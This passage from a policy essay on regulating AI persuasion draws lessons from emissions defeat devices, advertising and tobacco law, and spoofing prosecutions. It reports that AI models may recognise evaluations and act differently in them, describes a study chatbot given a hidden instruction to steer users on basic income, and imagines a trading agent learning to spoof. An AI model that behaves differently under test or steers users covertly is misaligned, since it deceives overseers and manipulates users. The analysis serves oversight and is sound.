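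Regulators missed this for years, and found out only because a small non-profit paid a university researcher to test two cars on the road. In an earlier case, in the 1990s, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused makers of truck engines of using software that kept the engines within the limits in the laboratory but favoured performance over clean exhaust on the road. The companies disputed the accusation but settled.

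An AI operator could do something similar by switching to gentler instructions whenever an account looked like a tester's. A model might also behave differently in tests without any such switch, because current models sometimes recognise evaluations. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026), reports increased signs of this. An inspector could find the operator's switch by reading the code, but if the model had learned to act differently in tests, there might be no such code to find.

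The closest equivalent of a road test is an experiment on ordinary users. Outsiders can also run one by recruiting people to use the public version of a chatbot. At $5 each, a trial with 5,600 participants would cost about $28,000, which a university or consumer group could afford. The regulator should require developers to hand over the raw data from their own trials, because even honest researchers make mistakes. Akbulut and colleagues, for example, had to revise some results after discovering an error in how they had filtered the data.

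The emissions law set an outcome limit and also banned "defeat devices", which made Volkswagen's software illegal in itself. A cap on AI persuasion would probably need a similar ban on detecting tests and behaving differently in them. The outcome limit would then depend on a mechanism ban and on inspectors who can enforce it.

### What an inspector can verify under a ban

A ban on hidden persuasion is easiest to enforce when the technique is written down. Velez and colleagues added a section headed "Private confidential goals" to their chatbot's system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to a model), telling it to "gently guide the conversation" towards or against a basic income. An inspector with access to the prompt could have proved the violation in minutes, whereas the researchers needed eight weeks and thousands of people to measure its effect.

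Asking the chatbot for its instructions would not have worked, since one of the two models on the platform did not disclose them in the researchers' checks.

An inspector who read only the prompt would also have missed steps that appear in the surrounding code. The researchers used another language model to check whether each mention of basic income sounded natural, and their software deleted some closing paragraphs that sounded forced. Inspectors can also use code and database settings to check compliance with some rules that don't concern wording, such as New York's ban on chatbots using a minor's health information after twelve hours.

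Training records can show an intention to persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues trained some of their chatbots on about 9,000 highly persuasive conversations. Files that match conversations with changes in opinion would be hard to explain otherwise. But an inspector who examined only a chatbot's own training would miss a separate model that picks its most persuasive replies, which the same experiments also used. An operator that rents a model from a developer may have no training records, and the inspector would then need access to both companies. The inspector would also learn little from the records about persuasive habits that a model picked up from ordinary training.

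To check for those habits, the inspector has to read what the chatbot writes. Velez and colleagues suggest that independent auditors could regularly send a chatbot the same prompts and check whether its answers become more political. This would work well for a chatbot that argues openly. The hidden instruction in their own study would have been harder to catch, because the chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations. In 100 ordinary conversations, an auditor would see three or four mentions on average, and might not notice them without already suspecting that subject.

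Test conversations can also give the wrong rate. Before the experiment, the researchers tried the instruction on 100 opening messages from real conversations, and the chatbot raised basic income in 30% of them when told to support it and 23% when told to oppose it. Those rates are about eight times the rate in live use, perhaps because the messages came from weeks when participants were paid to do tasks such as researching economic data. Simulated users cause a similar problem. Akbulut and colleagues found manipulative cues more than twice as often in the model's replies to simulated users as in those to real people, with or without manipulative instructions.

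Logs of real conversations avoid this problem, and they contain no test for the chatbot to detect. A small sample also gives a precise estimate. If 8.8% of 1,000 randomly chosen replies contain a cue, the margin of error is less than 2 percentage points. The main obstacles are users' privacy and the risk that an operator deletes or withholds the worst conversations.

But a person or program has to recognise the cues. On clear examples labelled by university experts, the AI judge that Akbulut and colleagues used found 93.8% of the cues, and 92.8% of the replies it flagged contained one. On difficult examples, people agreed with only 69.9% of its flags. The researchers validated the judge only on conversations about public policy, so it might do worse on financial advice or companionship.

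When violations are rare, even a good detector's flags can be mostly false alarms. Suppose it finds 94% of cues and wrongly flags 2% of harmless replies, about the share the judge flagged when the model was only helping a simulated person decide. If 1% of replies contain a cue, the detector flags 2.9% of all replies, and only about a third of those flags are correct. If 30% contain a cue, 95% of the flags are correct. Automated detection can therefore identify a heavily manipulative chatbot quite reliably, but it can't justify a penalty for a single message unless a person checks it.

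Human reviewers can't always establish whether a reply used a banned technique. Akbulut and colleagues asked experts to review a small number of the difficult replies and measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance. The experts' agreement with the AI judge was 0.15, and their agreement with ordinary people was −0.046. A better detector would not solve this, because people disagree about what counts as an appeal to guilt or an exaggerated danger. A legislature could reduce the disagreement by banning only clear cases, such as a chatbot that claims to be human, or by publishing labelled examples of what it intends to prohibit.

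## Evasion and measurement in advertising law

Advertising regulators have used both models for more than half a century. They have banned certain techniques and media, and they have acted against advertisers because of what audiences came to believe.

### A ban that nobody seems to break

Article 9 of the European Union's *Directive 2010/13/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2010), known as the Audiovisual Media Services Directive, provides that commercial communications "shall not use subliminal techniques". The ban applies whatever the advertiser intended and whether or not the technique works. British law similarly forbids broadcasters to use techniques that influence viewers without their full awareness.

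The United States has much less law on the subject. *Subliminal perception* (1979), an entry in the rules of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting, only refers to a public notice from 1974 and a bulletin from 1977. In 2000 a Republican television advertisement briefly flashed the word "RATS" during an attack on Al Gore's drug plan. The FCC looked into it and closed the matter without a penalty.

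European regulators seem to have had little occasion to use their clause either. It may have deterred advertisers, but it seems more likely that few of them wanted a technique with so little evidence behind it. The experiment that made it famous was a hoax. Regulators would see no violations in either case, so a lack of violations is weak evidence that a ban achieved anything.

Compliance can also be high because a ban covers very little. EUbusiness reports that a check of the 100 most frequently broadcast television advertisements in the EU found few breaches of the directive's rules on protecting minors. The number was low because of the rules' detailed wording, and advertisers still frequently used techniques aimed at minors.

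The EU AI Act extends the subliminal ban to AI, as Radel-Cormann notes in *Prohibited AI practices* (2025), but a text chatbot has no obvious equivalent of a flashed image, because the user can read every word. Article 9 also requires advertising to be readily recognisable and prohibits surreptitious advertising, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Audiovisual commercial communications*. These rules fit chatbots better, and would cover one that promotes sponsored books without disclosing the sponsorship.

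### Cigarette money moves to the next medium

Tobacco is a better test, because companies advertised cigarettes heavily and governments often banned the advertising one medium at a time. The United States banned cigarette advertising on television and radio from January 1971. The table shows what cigarette companies reported spending, in millions of dollars.

| Medium | 1970 | 1971 | 1974 |
|---|---|---|---|
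| Television and radio | 217.4 | 2.2 | 0 |
| Newspapers | 14.7 | 59.3 | 80.5 |
| Magazines | 49.5 | 98.3 | 114.6 |
| Outdoor and public transport | 11.7 | 60.6 | 71.4 |
| Direct and other | 21.4 | 31.2 | 40.3 |
| Total | 314.7 | 251.6 | 306.8 |

Spending fell by a fifth in the first year and had nearly recovered by 1974. Prices rose by about 27% over those four years, so in real terms the companies were still spending about 23% less than before the ban. Sales per adult nevertheless rose from 3,969 cigarettes in 1970 to 4,112 in 1973.

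The ban also removed advertising against smoking, so the rise in sales doesn't prove that the ban failed. *Advertising bans as a means of tobacco control policy* (Quentin, Neubauer and colleagues, 2007) explains that broadcasters had to run one anti-smoking announcement for every five tobacco advertisements until the ban ended that duty. Five of the 15 studies of the American ban that the paper reviewed found a statistically significant fall in smoking.

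*The Effect of Advertising on Tobacco and Alcohol Consumption* (Saffer, 2003) explains why a partial ban might do little. Each extra advertisement adds less to sales than the one before, and cigarette companies advertise so much that the last ones may add almost nothing. A company that loses one medium can move its advertising money to others, though at a somewhat lower return.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company splits an advertising budget of 100 equally among four media, and that its sales from each medium equal ten times the square root of what it spends there. Its total sales from advertising are 200. If the government bans one medium, the company splits the budget among the other three and still makes sales of 173. Sales fall to 141 with two media, 100 with one, and zero with none. Each ban reduces sales by more than the one before, from 27 for the first to 100 for the last.

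In *Tobacco Advertising* (1999), Saffer and Chaloupka found a pattern like this in real data. They classified countries' policies as weak, limited or comprehensive, and estimated that comprehensive bans cut tobacco consumption by 6.3%, while limited bans had little or no effect. Their 2000 version used data from 22 wealthy countries between 1970 and 1992, and controlled for prices, income, unemployment and lasting differences between countries. According to Quentin and colleagues, it implied that comprehensive bans in all of these countries would reduce tobacco consumption by 5.4% and cigarette consumption by 7.4%.

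These estimates depend on using only the years from 1984 onward. *The impact of tobacco advertising bans on consumption in developing countries* (Blecher, 2008) reports that over the whole period, the coefficients for comprehensive bans were positive, though generally not significant. Saffer and Chaloupka thought this was because the bans varied too little in the early years.

Their main critic, Nelson, studied 20 countries from 1970 to 1995 in *Cigarette Demand, Structural Change, and Advertising Bans* and found no effect from bans of any severity. Nelson argued that earlier researchers had mishandled long-running trends in smoking, missed a break in the data around 1985, and ignored the possibility that declining smoking causes bans by making them politically easier.

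Blecher replies that Nelson reported results selectively and didn't control for changes in attitudes that affected all countries in the same year. Blecher's study of 51 countries, 30 of them developing, found that limited bans also reduce smoking, though comprehensive ones reduce it far more. Saffer describes a study of alcohol advertising, written with Dhaval Dave, that allowed for drinking levels to affect bans as well as bans to affect drinking. It still estimated that one additional ban cuts drinking by 5% to 8%.

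A more recent meta-analysis pooled 16 studies and linked tobacco advertising bans to 20% lower odds of smoking and a 37% lower risk of starting, but found no link with quitting, as the BMJ Group reported in January 2025. Most of the studies examined partial bans, which counts against the view that only comprehensive bans work, but most were observational and had at least a moderate risk of bias. Overall, comprehensive bans probably reduce smoking by several percent. The evidence that partial bans reduce smoking is weaker. The evidence that companies shift their spending to marketing that is still allowed is stronger than the evidence that either kind of ban reduces smoking.

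American tobacco companies agreed in 1998 to give up billboards. The Interagency Committee on Smoking and Health later heard that they had shifted resources to advertising and promotion in shops and had advertised more in magazines, particularly those with many young readers. Between 1999 and 2000, their spending on outdoor advertising fell by 83%, but their total spending on advertising and promotion rose by 16% to a record $9.57 billion. In 2021, according to the FTC, price discounts made up 86% of the $8.06 billion they spent.

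Someone who objects to cigarette advertising because it manipulates people could call this a success, since a lower price misleads nobody. But people buy more cigarettes when they are cheaper, so someone who wants less smoking would be less pleased.

An AI operator can switch techniques far more easily than a cigarette company could switch from television to magazines, because it may only need to edit a prompt. In the petition experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, all eight persuasion strategies worked and several did about equally well. A law that banned two or three of them would resemble a limited advertising ban, because operators could switch to the others.

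A comprehensive ban is also harder to write for AI, because a chatbot can hardly hold a conversation without influencing the user, whereas a shop can sell cigarettes without advertising them. The nearest equivalents are bans on a whole subject, such as elections, or a whole product, such as AI companions for minors.

### Platforms that left the market

Companies sometimes abandon a subject entirely when the law regulates it but doesn't ban it. The EU's regulation on political advertising allows such advertisements. According to the European Commission's *Transparency and targeting of political advertising*, it sets common standards for transparency and targeting, and has applied in full since 10 October 2025. Publishers must label political advertisements and provide a notice with details such as who paid for them. The law firm Osborne Clarke (2025) notes that the regulation defines political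 advertising broadly and applies in any medium, wherever the sponsor is based.

Google announced in November 2024 that it would stop showing political advertisements in the EU (Liberties, *Hungary's Online Political Advertising Market in Transition*, 2025). Meta made a similar announcement in July 2025, calling the rules "unworkable" and citing "significant operational challenges and legal uncertainties" (AP News, *Meta will cease political ads in European Union by fall*, 2025).

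Meta also stopped accepting advertisements on social issues, and *Gloomy times ahead for European political advertising* (Kész, 2025) describes the consequences for think tanks and charities. Pulse Z estimates that the two companies' exit removed about €87 million in annual spending, and reports that much of the activity moved to ordinary posts and to influencers. The regulation still applies if a party pays an influencer, but a regulator would find that payment harder to spot than an advertisement in a platform's public library. The regulation may therefore have made some political persuasion less visible, contrary to its purpose.

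It isn't clear which part of the law made the platforms leave. Who Targets Me's *How (and why) to fix political ads in the EU* notes that Meta specifically objected to the targeting provisions, so it might have stayed if the law had only required labels. Leaving also cost little. Even if Meta had received the entire €87 million, that would have been less than 0.1% of its annual revenue.

The developer of a general-purpose assistant could make the same calculation. It probably earns little from conversations about elections, so it might respond to a strict persuasion law by refusing to discuss them. An outcome limit could produce this result as easily as a mechanism ban, since testing might cost more than the conversations are worth. The operator of a companion app is in a different position because it sells emotional conversation.

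### What the audience is likely to believe

American law on deceptive advertising depends much less on the medium or the technique. The FTC (2016), restating its 1983 policy, considers a representation, omission or practice deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably in the circumstances and is material, meaning likely to affect what consumers do or decide about the product. Lesley Fair (2019) adds that the agency doesn't have to prove actual injury.

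The test is an unusual outcome limit because it concerns a probable effect on people's beliefs and choices, but not the harm that follows. James Miller, the FTC's chairman in the early 1980s, wanted Congress to require evidence of injury, according to BBB National Programs' *Politics Aside, Advertising Gains Guidance on Deception and Substantiation in the 1980s*. The congressional committee that oversaw the agency rebuked him.

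Two commissioners dissented from the 1983 policy for the opposite reason. They feared that its new wording would protect fewer people than the FTC's earlier test, which was whether an advertisement had a "tendency and capacity to mislead". New York's chatbot act uses nearly the same wording as the earlier test in its rules for minors.

The FTC makes its own work easier by presuming that certain claims are material. *Deceptive and Unfair Practices* lists them: any express claim, any implied claim the advertiser intended, and claims that significantly involve health, safety or a product's central characteristics. The company can try to rebut the presumption. Under the FTC's *Policy Statement on Deception*, the agency can identify some implied claims from the advertisement itself, but for others it needs outside evidence that reasonable consumers would take the advertisement to make the claim.

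The evidence the FTC would need against a chatbot would depend on how directly the chatbot makes a false claim. If a companion chatbot tells a user "I'm a real person", the FTC would need little more than the transcript. A line like "I'll lie awake thinking about you" implies that the chatbot has a body and feelings, but many users would treat it as fiction, so the FTC might have to find out how many take it literally.

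### How many people have to be misled

American companies can also sue competitors for false advertising under the federal Lanham Act. If a claim is literally false, the court doesn't need to know how consumers understood it. If the claim is true or ambiguous but gives a false impression, the plaintiff usually needs a consumer survey.

In a typical survey, researchers randomly assign potential customers to see either the advertisement or, as a control group, a version without the disputed element. Both groups answer questions about what they understood the advertisement to mean. Subtracting the control group's result corrects for people who guessed or already held the false belief.

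Suppose that 38% of 300 people who see the real advertisement then hold the false belief, compared with 20% of 300 people in the control group. The net share misled is 18%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 11% to 25%.

Courts have not agreed on a minimum, but they often accept a net share of about 20% and tend to reject one below 10%. The result in the example could be anywhere from barely enough to more than enough. In 1973 a federal appeals court said it would be hard to overturn the FTC's finding that a Firestone tire advertisement was deceptive if it had misled 15%, or even 10%, of buyers. The FTC's 1983 policy refers to a "significant minority" of reasonable consumers but gives no percentage.

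Courts can also treat similar survey results differently. In 2002 a federal appeals court accepted a survey in which the name and advertising of Mylanta Night Time Strength, a heartburn medicine, misled 15% of people. In 2011 the same court disregarded a survey in which about 18% of consumers thought Havana Club, a rum made in Puerto Rico, came from Cuba or contained Cuban ingredients. The court reasoned that no reasonable consumer could be misled because the label truthfully said "Puerto Rican Rum".

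Experts mostly criticize each other's survey methods, such as asking leading questions, surveying people who would never buy the product, or choosing a control that favors their own side. If the defendant's expert in the example used a control advertisement that still hinted at the false claim, 30% of the control group might believe it. The net share would then fall from 18% to 8%, although the real advertisement misled just as many people.

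Opposing experts can be far apart, as a dispute over a plastics additive shows. The FTC accused the seller, ECM BioFilms, of implying that treated plastic would break down within a few years. The agency's expert collected about 29,000 answers through single-question Google surveys, while the company's expert interviewed 400 people by telephone. An administrative judge rejected the Google survey, but the FTC's commissioners overruled the judge and relied on the survey alongside others. A federal appeals court upheld their decision in 2017.

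Courts can therefore work with statistical evidence of an effect on beliefs, and have done so for decades even when the surveys were imperfect. But they treat the percentage as evidence for a judgement about deception, not as a limit that decides the case. A statute that set the limit at 15% would settle how many misled people are too many, but it would make disputes about the control group more important, because a difference of one percentage point could then decide the case.

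### A blacklist with a general clause behind it

European consumer law combines the two models in layers. The EU's 2005 Unfair Commercial Practices Directive has an annex of practices that are unfair in all circumstances. The original list had 31 items, and the EU has since added more. An authority that proves a trader used a listed practice doesn't have to show that the practice influenced anyone.

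Beyond the list, broader rules prohibit misleading and aggressive practices that are likely to make the average consumer take a decision they would not otherwise have taken. Finally, a general clause prohibits practices that fall short of professional diligence and materially distort, or are likely to distort, the average consumer's economic behaviour.

One listed practice is an appeal to guilt in which a trader explicitly tells consumers that the trader's job or livelihood will be at risk if they don't buy. An AI companion that pleads with a user not to leave has no livelihood to lose, so an authority would have to use the broader layers and show that the plea was likely to affect a decision. The Commission's 2021 guidance makes this easier because it counts continuing to use a service as a decision the directive covers.

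Another item on the blacklist requires companies to disclose clearly when someone has paid for a product to rank higher in search results. It could apply to the shopping assistant that recommends €64 headphones for a hidden commission, if a court treats the assistant's recommendation as a search result. The €4 loss was too small for Article 5 of the AI Act, but the blacklist applies regardless of the size of the loss.

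*Mapping the Scholarship of Dark Pattern Regulation* (Yi and Li, 2024) reviewed 65 studies and found that regulators struggle to decide which designs are wrong and to identify harm that a court can act on. A blacklist avoids both problems for the practices it names. The general clause covers unlisted designs but leaves regulators with both problems.

Brenncke tries to make that judgement more predictable by sorting dark patterns into six kinds of autonomy violation, including getting people to agree to contracts without reflection and making a choice harder to carry out. Brenncke also argues that EU laws on dark patterns protect consumers with ordinary biases, not just perfectly rational ones. The EU's Court of Justice moved in this direction in 2024, when it accepted that cognitive biases can impair the average consumer's decisions.

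The layered system hasn't ended manipulative selling. Brenncke cites a check by the Commission and national authorities, published in January 2023, that found manipulative practices on 148 of 399 online shops. Forty-two used fake countdown timers, although false claims about limited time had been on the blacklist for fifteen years. Authorities can act only after they find a timer, which a shop can add in minutes.

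### When only one person sees the message

Violations are even harder to find in AI conversations. The European Commission learns about breaches of the audiovisual directive from sources such as complaints and a consultant's monitoring of broadcasts. Anyone with a television can record an advertisement, and a competitor that is losing sales has a reason to do so. Competitors and consultants can't see private conversations with a chatbot, and users may not know that it told other people something different.

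Existing law deals better with messages that reach only one person. In a Hungarian case from 2015, a cable company had given a customer the wrong end date for a subscription. The Court of Justice held that this could be a misleading commercial practice even though it affected only one consumer. By the same reasoning, one false statement by a company's chatbot could be a misleading practice, and the authority wouldn't have to prove that it was part of a campaign.

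Survey evidence is harder to apply to chatbots. In an advertising case, everyone in the test group sees the same advertisement, so a single exhibit shows both what the company said and how people understood it. With a chatbot, each participant has a different conversation. The survey measures how often the product misleads people, but not whether it misled a particular customer. The customer's transcript can show that, but not how often the product misleads others. To prove both, an authority would need the transcript and a trial of the version that produced it, so the law would have to require operators to keep old versions as well as old conversations.

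## Proof and enforcement in securities and commodities law

American commodities law has tried both models against price manipulation in futures markets, where traders agree now on a price for later delivery of corn, copper or electricity. Until 2010 the main prohibition depended on an outcome, an artificial price. Congress then added a ban on one technique, spoofing. Spoofing has been easier to prove than an artificial price, but prosecutors still have to show what the trader intended. That requirement would cause problems for a legislature that copied the ban for AI.

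### The missing price

The Commodity Exchange Act prohibits price manipulation without defining it. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates these markets, adopted a four-part test. Kagan, Berkovitz and colleagues, in *DiPlacido v. CFTC*, a brief that the government filed in the Supreme Court, list what the agency has to prove:

- the accused had the ability to influence market prices;
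- the accused specifically intended to influence them;
- artificial prices existed;
- the accused caused the artificial prices.

Courts have described an artificial price as one that doesn't reflect the basic forces of supply and demand. But every order, including a manipulator's, is part of supply or demand. To call a price artificial, the agency has to estimate the unobserved price that would have existed without the suspect orders.

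Suppose an electricity contract closes at $32. The agency's economist estimates from fuel costs that it would have closed at $30 without the alleged manipulation. The defendant's economist uses prices in a neighbouring region to estimate $31.80, and a 20-cent difference could be an ordinary daily movement. A judge can't rerun the day to find out who is right. Daniel Nathan, a former deputy director of enforcement at the CFTC, says in *CFTC flexes muscles in Kraft, DRW cases* that each side would bring its own economists, and that the easiest course for a judge or jury was to conclude that nobody had shown the price was artificial.

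### One victory in 35 years

Anthony DiPlacido was a floor broker on the New York Mercantile Exchange, which calculated each day's official price for electricity futures from trades in the last two minutes. Two traders at the energy company Avista held private contracts whose value depended on that price, and DiPlacido moved the price for them on four occasions in 1998. He pushed it down by offering large numbers of contracts for less than buyers were already bidding, and pushed it up by bidding more than sellers were asking.

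Trading this way loses money on the futures, but the private contracts can gain more than that. As a hypothetical example, if Avista overpaid by $1 per unit on 10,000 units of electricity, it would lose $10,000. If that raised the official price by $1 and its private contracts covered 100,000 units, it would gain $100,000 on those contracts.

The CFTC had unusually good evidence, including recordings of DiPlacido and the Avista traders planning the scheme, and testimony from DiPlacido's assistant about code words and attempts to hide evidence from the exchange's investigators. The agency proved the outcome, artificial prices, largely by proving the technique. It relied on the needlessly bad prices at which he traded, and on expert testimony that artificial prices were a "reasonably probable consequence" of such large trades in a thin market.

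Even so, the case was slow. The CFTC filed its complaint in 2001, and a federal appeals court upheld the main findings in October 2009, eleven years after the trades. The agency had raised the penalty from $500,000 to $1 million on internal review, and the court reduced it to $680,000.

DiPlacido is generally considered the only manipulation case the CFTC has won in court. According to Bloomberg Law's *Recent Developments in CFTC Enforcement*, Commissioner Bart Chilton said in 2009 that the agency had won only one such case in its 35-year history. The count was still one when Chilton (2013) called the old standard "too high a hurdle" in *Concurrence of Commissioner Bart Chilton in the Matter of JPMorgan Chase, N.A*.

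Chilton counted one win but not the losses or the cases the agency never brought, so his figure doesn't show how often the agency succeeded. Many defendants also settled. Energy Risk's *Will CFTC's new powers lead to more market manipulation cases?* reports that these settlements contained no admission of wrongdoing and rarely exceeded $20 million. Some defendants probably settled because they expected to lose, so the test had some use. But a trader with good lawyers and no incriminating recordings had little reason to fear a trial.

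The outcome of a later case depended largely on the meaning of "artificial". The CFTC accused the trader Don Wilson and his firm, DRW, of manipulating the price of an interest rate contract. Wilson had moved the price, and he admitted trying to. He argued that the contract was worth more than its official price, so his bids brought the price closer to the contract's true value. In December 2018 the judge ruled that the CFTC had not proved manipulation. In *Decision in DRW Makes It Even Harder For The CFTC To Prove*, Goelman (2019), a former head of the CFTC's enforcement division, regarded the ruling as a further obstacle for the agency.

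### Can anyone define manipulation objectively?

Long before the DRW case, Daniel Fischel and David Ross argued in *Should the Law Prohibit "Manipulation" in Financial Markets?* (1991) that no objective definition of manipulation would work. They rejected definitions based on artificial prices and on interference with supply and demand. An investor who expects good news and a manipulator who expects none can place identical orders and move the price by the same amount, so they differ only in their intent.

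Fischel and Ross also thought that manipulation through real trades would mostly be self-defeating, because buying raises the price the manipulator pays and selling later lowers the price the manipulator receives. They therefore wanted the law to stop prohibiting real trades as manipulative, whatever the trader's intent, and to treat fictitious trades as fraud.

The legal scholar Steve Thel replied in *$850,000 in Six Minutes* (1994) that a trader can profit from moving a price if another contract's payout depends on that price. DiPlacido's trades worked this way. This is a good answer to the claim that manipulation defeats itself, but it doesn't define manipulation objectively.

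Brattle Group's *Losing Money to Increase Profits* (2011) attempts one, with separate quantitative assessments of intent and of artificial price. The sign of manipulation is a trade that loses money on its own but increases the profit on a linked position. This would identify DiPlacido's trades without any recordings. It would be less reliable for a company that accepts a bad price because it has to close a position by the end of the day and happens to hold a linked contract. DiPlacido similarly objected that the CFTC's approach would make ordinary hedging illegal. Kagan and colleagues answered that people who hedge lawfully don't intend to manipulate prices. That answer is reasonable, but it relies on intent again, as Fischel and Ross would have predicted.

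### A ban on orders that nobody means to fill

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 made spoofing illegal, defining it as "bidding or offering with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution".

Spoofing exploits the order book, the public list of offers to buy and sell that nobody has accepted yet. For example, a trader might want to buy five corn contracts for $3.04 a bushel, slightly less than other buyers are offering.

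| Price per bushel | Other traders' orders | The spoofer's orders |
|---|---|---|
| $3.07 | 30 contracts to sell | 100 contracts to sell |
| $3.06 | 20 contracts to sell | 100 contracts to sell |
| $3.05 | 20 contracts to buy | None |
| $3.04 | None | 5 contracts to buy |
| $3.03 | 30 contracts to buy | None |

Without the two large orders, the book would look balanced, with 50 contracts for sale and 55 wanted, but they raise the number for sale to 250. Other traders' programs predict that the price will soon fall. The buyers at $3.05 withdraw, and a worried seller accepts $3.04. The spoofer gets the five contracts at that price and cancels the two large orders. Once the market recovers, the spoofer posts a small order to sell at $3.06 and large orders to buy, which lead other traders to expect a rise and buy the five contracts. Each contract covers 5,000 bushels, so a gain of two cents a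 bushel on all five is worth $500.

Under the four-part test, the CFTC would have to show that $3.04 was an artificial price, when buyers had been offering $3.05 a moment earlier and the price often moves by a cent. Under the spoofing ban, it has to show only that the trader never meant to sell the 200 contracts.

Michael Coscia, the first person convicted of the offence, used a program that followed this pattern for about ten weeks from August 2011. *USA v. Michael Coscia* (Ripple, 2017), the appeals court opinion that upheld his conviction, describes one round in copper futures. Coscia sold five contracts and bought five back one price step lower in about two thirds of a second. A step is worth $12.50 per contract, so the round earned $62.50. He would have needed about 22,000 such rounds to make the $1.4 million he earned from the whole scheme.

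A law that required significant harm from each act would have covered almost none of this, just as Article 5 of the EU AI Act probably doesn't cover a shopping assistant that costs each user €4. The losses added up for firms that traded with Coscia often. One lost $480 in 400 milliseconds, and another probably lost hundreds of thousands of dollars in total. But prosecutors didn't need those losses to prove spoofing, and Ripple notes that a conviction doesn't require proof of market manipulation. Coscia received a three-year prison sentence for spoofing and commodities fraud.

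### Telling a spoof from an ordinary cancelled order

Coscia's lawyers objected that high-frequency traders, whose programs trade in fractions of a second, cancel 98% of their orders anyway. On the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, 99.92% of Coscia's large orders went unfilled, which looks similar. If the ban covered everyone who cancels nearly all their orders, it would cover much of the industry.

Ripple answered that the ban depends on what traders intend when they place an order. A trader who posts a "fill-or-kill" order, which the exchange cancels unless someone fills it immediately, wants it filled, while a spoofer never wants the large order filled.

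The jury inferred Coscia's intent from several kinds of evidence:

- Other traders usually had one typical order size and one cancellation rate. Coscia had two of each, and on the Chicago exchange 35.61% of his small orders were filled, against 0.08% of the large ones.
- Only 0.57% of his large orders stayed on the market for more than a second, compared with 65% of those from other high-frequency traders.
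- His program cancelled the large orders after a set time, usually in milliseconds, or as soon as anyone filled part of one, or once the small orders had gone through.
- The programmer testified that Coscia had asked for something that would act "like a decoy".

Coscia also argued that his orders were real, because anyone quick enough could have accepted them, and some people did. This resembles Fischel and Ross's point that a real trade is the same trade whatever its motive. The court replied that the orders created a deceptive impression of market movement, even if each was genuine while it lasted.

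One harder case is a trader who wants 20 contracts, posts orders for 100 because most orders go unfilled, and plans to cancel the rest once 20 are filled. She intends to cancel most of her orders, but she isn't trying to deceive anyone. In FindKnowDo's *Seventh Circuit Upholds First Criminal Conviction for Spoofing*, the commentator Bob Zwirb praises the court's distinction but finds that the definition of spoofing still seems to cover well-accepted trading.

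Juries don't always infer intent. According to *Anti-Spoofing Enforcement 2018 Year in Review* (2019), the second criminal spoofing trial ever held ended in an acquittal. A technique ban can therefore remove the dispute between economists about the true price but still leave a dispute about the defendant's intent.

### Why the number of cases rose

The CFTC brought many more manipulation and spoofing cases after the ban, but most of the increase came in fiscal 2018 or later. McDonald (2018), in *Speech of Enforcement Director James M. McDonald Regarding Enforcement trends*, gave an average of about six a year from 2009 to 2017 and a total of 26 in fiscal 2018. The CFTC's *FY 2019 Division of Enforcement Annual Report* (2019) put the earlier average at about five and counted 16 cases in 2019. The CFTC's *FY2020 Annual Report* (2020) counted another 16, out of a record 113 actions of all kinds.

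The averages don't cleanly separate the years before the spoofing ban from the years after it. The ban took effect in July 2011, so it was already in force for more than six years of the 2009 to 2017 period. If the ban alone had made cases easy, the jump should have come well before 2018.

Other things had also changed by then. In 2017 the agency moved its market surveillance unit, with its economists and statisticians, into the enforcement division. It also acquired more data, set up a spoofing task force and offered lower penalties to traders who informed on others. Corporate Compliance Insights also cites new leadership and the timing of complex cases, since some of the work behind the 2018 total must have been done in earlier years. Trading had moved from the exchange floor to electronic order books, which made spoofing easier both to commit and to detect.

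Dodd-Frank also gave the CFTC a broader tool, Rule 180.1, against manipulative and deceptive devices. The law firm Skadden (2017) explains that the rule covers reckless as well as intentional conduct, and that the agency doesn't have to prove anyone created or meant to create an artificial price. In 2013 the agency used it to obtain $100 million from JPMorgan, which admitted to a recklessly aggressive trading strategy. The published counts combine spoofing with other manipulation, so they can't show how much of the increase came from the spoofing ban and how much from this rule.

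The ban probably helped, because the agency could not have had a spoofing task force if spoofing were not an offence. But the ban seems to have produced few cases until the agency had the staff and data to find them.

JPMorgan's later settlement supports this. In September 2020 the bank agreed to pay $920.2 million, the largest amount the CFTC had ever imposed. The CFTC (2020) found that JPMorgan traders, including the heads of two trading desks, had placed hundreds of thousands of spoof orders in precious metals and Treasury futures between 2008 and 2016. The exchanges had a record of every order. The spoofing continued even though JPMorgan's own surveillance had raised alerts, one of its traders had made allegations and the CFTC had asked questions. Two traders eventually agreed to cooperate with the CFTC, giving it direct evidence of intent.

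The US Securities and Exchange Commission obtained another $35 million from the bank's brokerage arm over trading in Treasury securities (SEC, 2020). Prosecutions have continued since then. *Hedge fund founder faces five years in prison for extensive market spoofing scheme* (Appel, 2026) reports one from June 2026.

### What carries over to AI

A chatbot's effect on opinion is easier to prove than a manipulator's effect on prices. Economists have to guess what a price would have been without the manipulator, whereas a control group can show what people would have believed without the chatbot. The CFTC's poor record of proving artificial prices is therefore weak evidence against a cap on opinion shift. It is much stronger evidence against a cap on rare injuries, because a court would again have to choose between competing experts.

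The evidence of technique carries over fairly well, provided that operators keep complete logs and inspectors can read them. The most useful comparison in Coscia's case was between two kinds of order he placed. An inspector could likewise compare how a shopping assistant treats sponsored and unsponsored products. If the assistant added a warning to 60% of its descriptions of unsponsored headphones and 5% of its descriptions of equally good sponsored ones, the pattern would suggest that the warnings served to promote the sponsored pairs. No single warning would prove this, since each might be accurate.

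False urgency is probably the closest equivalent of a spoof order. If a chatbot says an offer ends tonight and it doesn't, that is a false signal about the market, and it can be checked against the operator's records. A ban on such claims would require proof that the claim was false, but not proof of intent.

Intent is harder to transfer to AI. Prosecutors didn't need to show that Coscia's program had intentions, because they could rely on what he had asked the programmer to build. They could likewise rely on an operator's hidden instruction to persuade. But suppose a firm trains an AI agent to maximise trading profits, and the agent learns by trial and error to post large orders and cancel them, though nobody asked it to use decoys. The firm could truthfully say that it never intended to cancel any particular order, and a court would have to decide whether the agent itself could have the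 required intent.

In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) say that a system intends a behaviour if one can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. They stress that this implies nothing about whether the system has a mind, and that designers remain responsible for it. They report that there is no consensus on how to measure intent.

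One definition they review, by Henry Ashton, borrows from criminal law and has four conditions. Applied to a companion chatbot that pleads with a departing user, they would work roughly like this:

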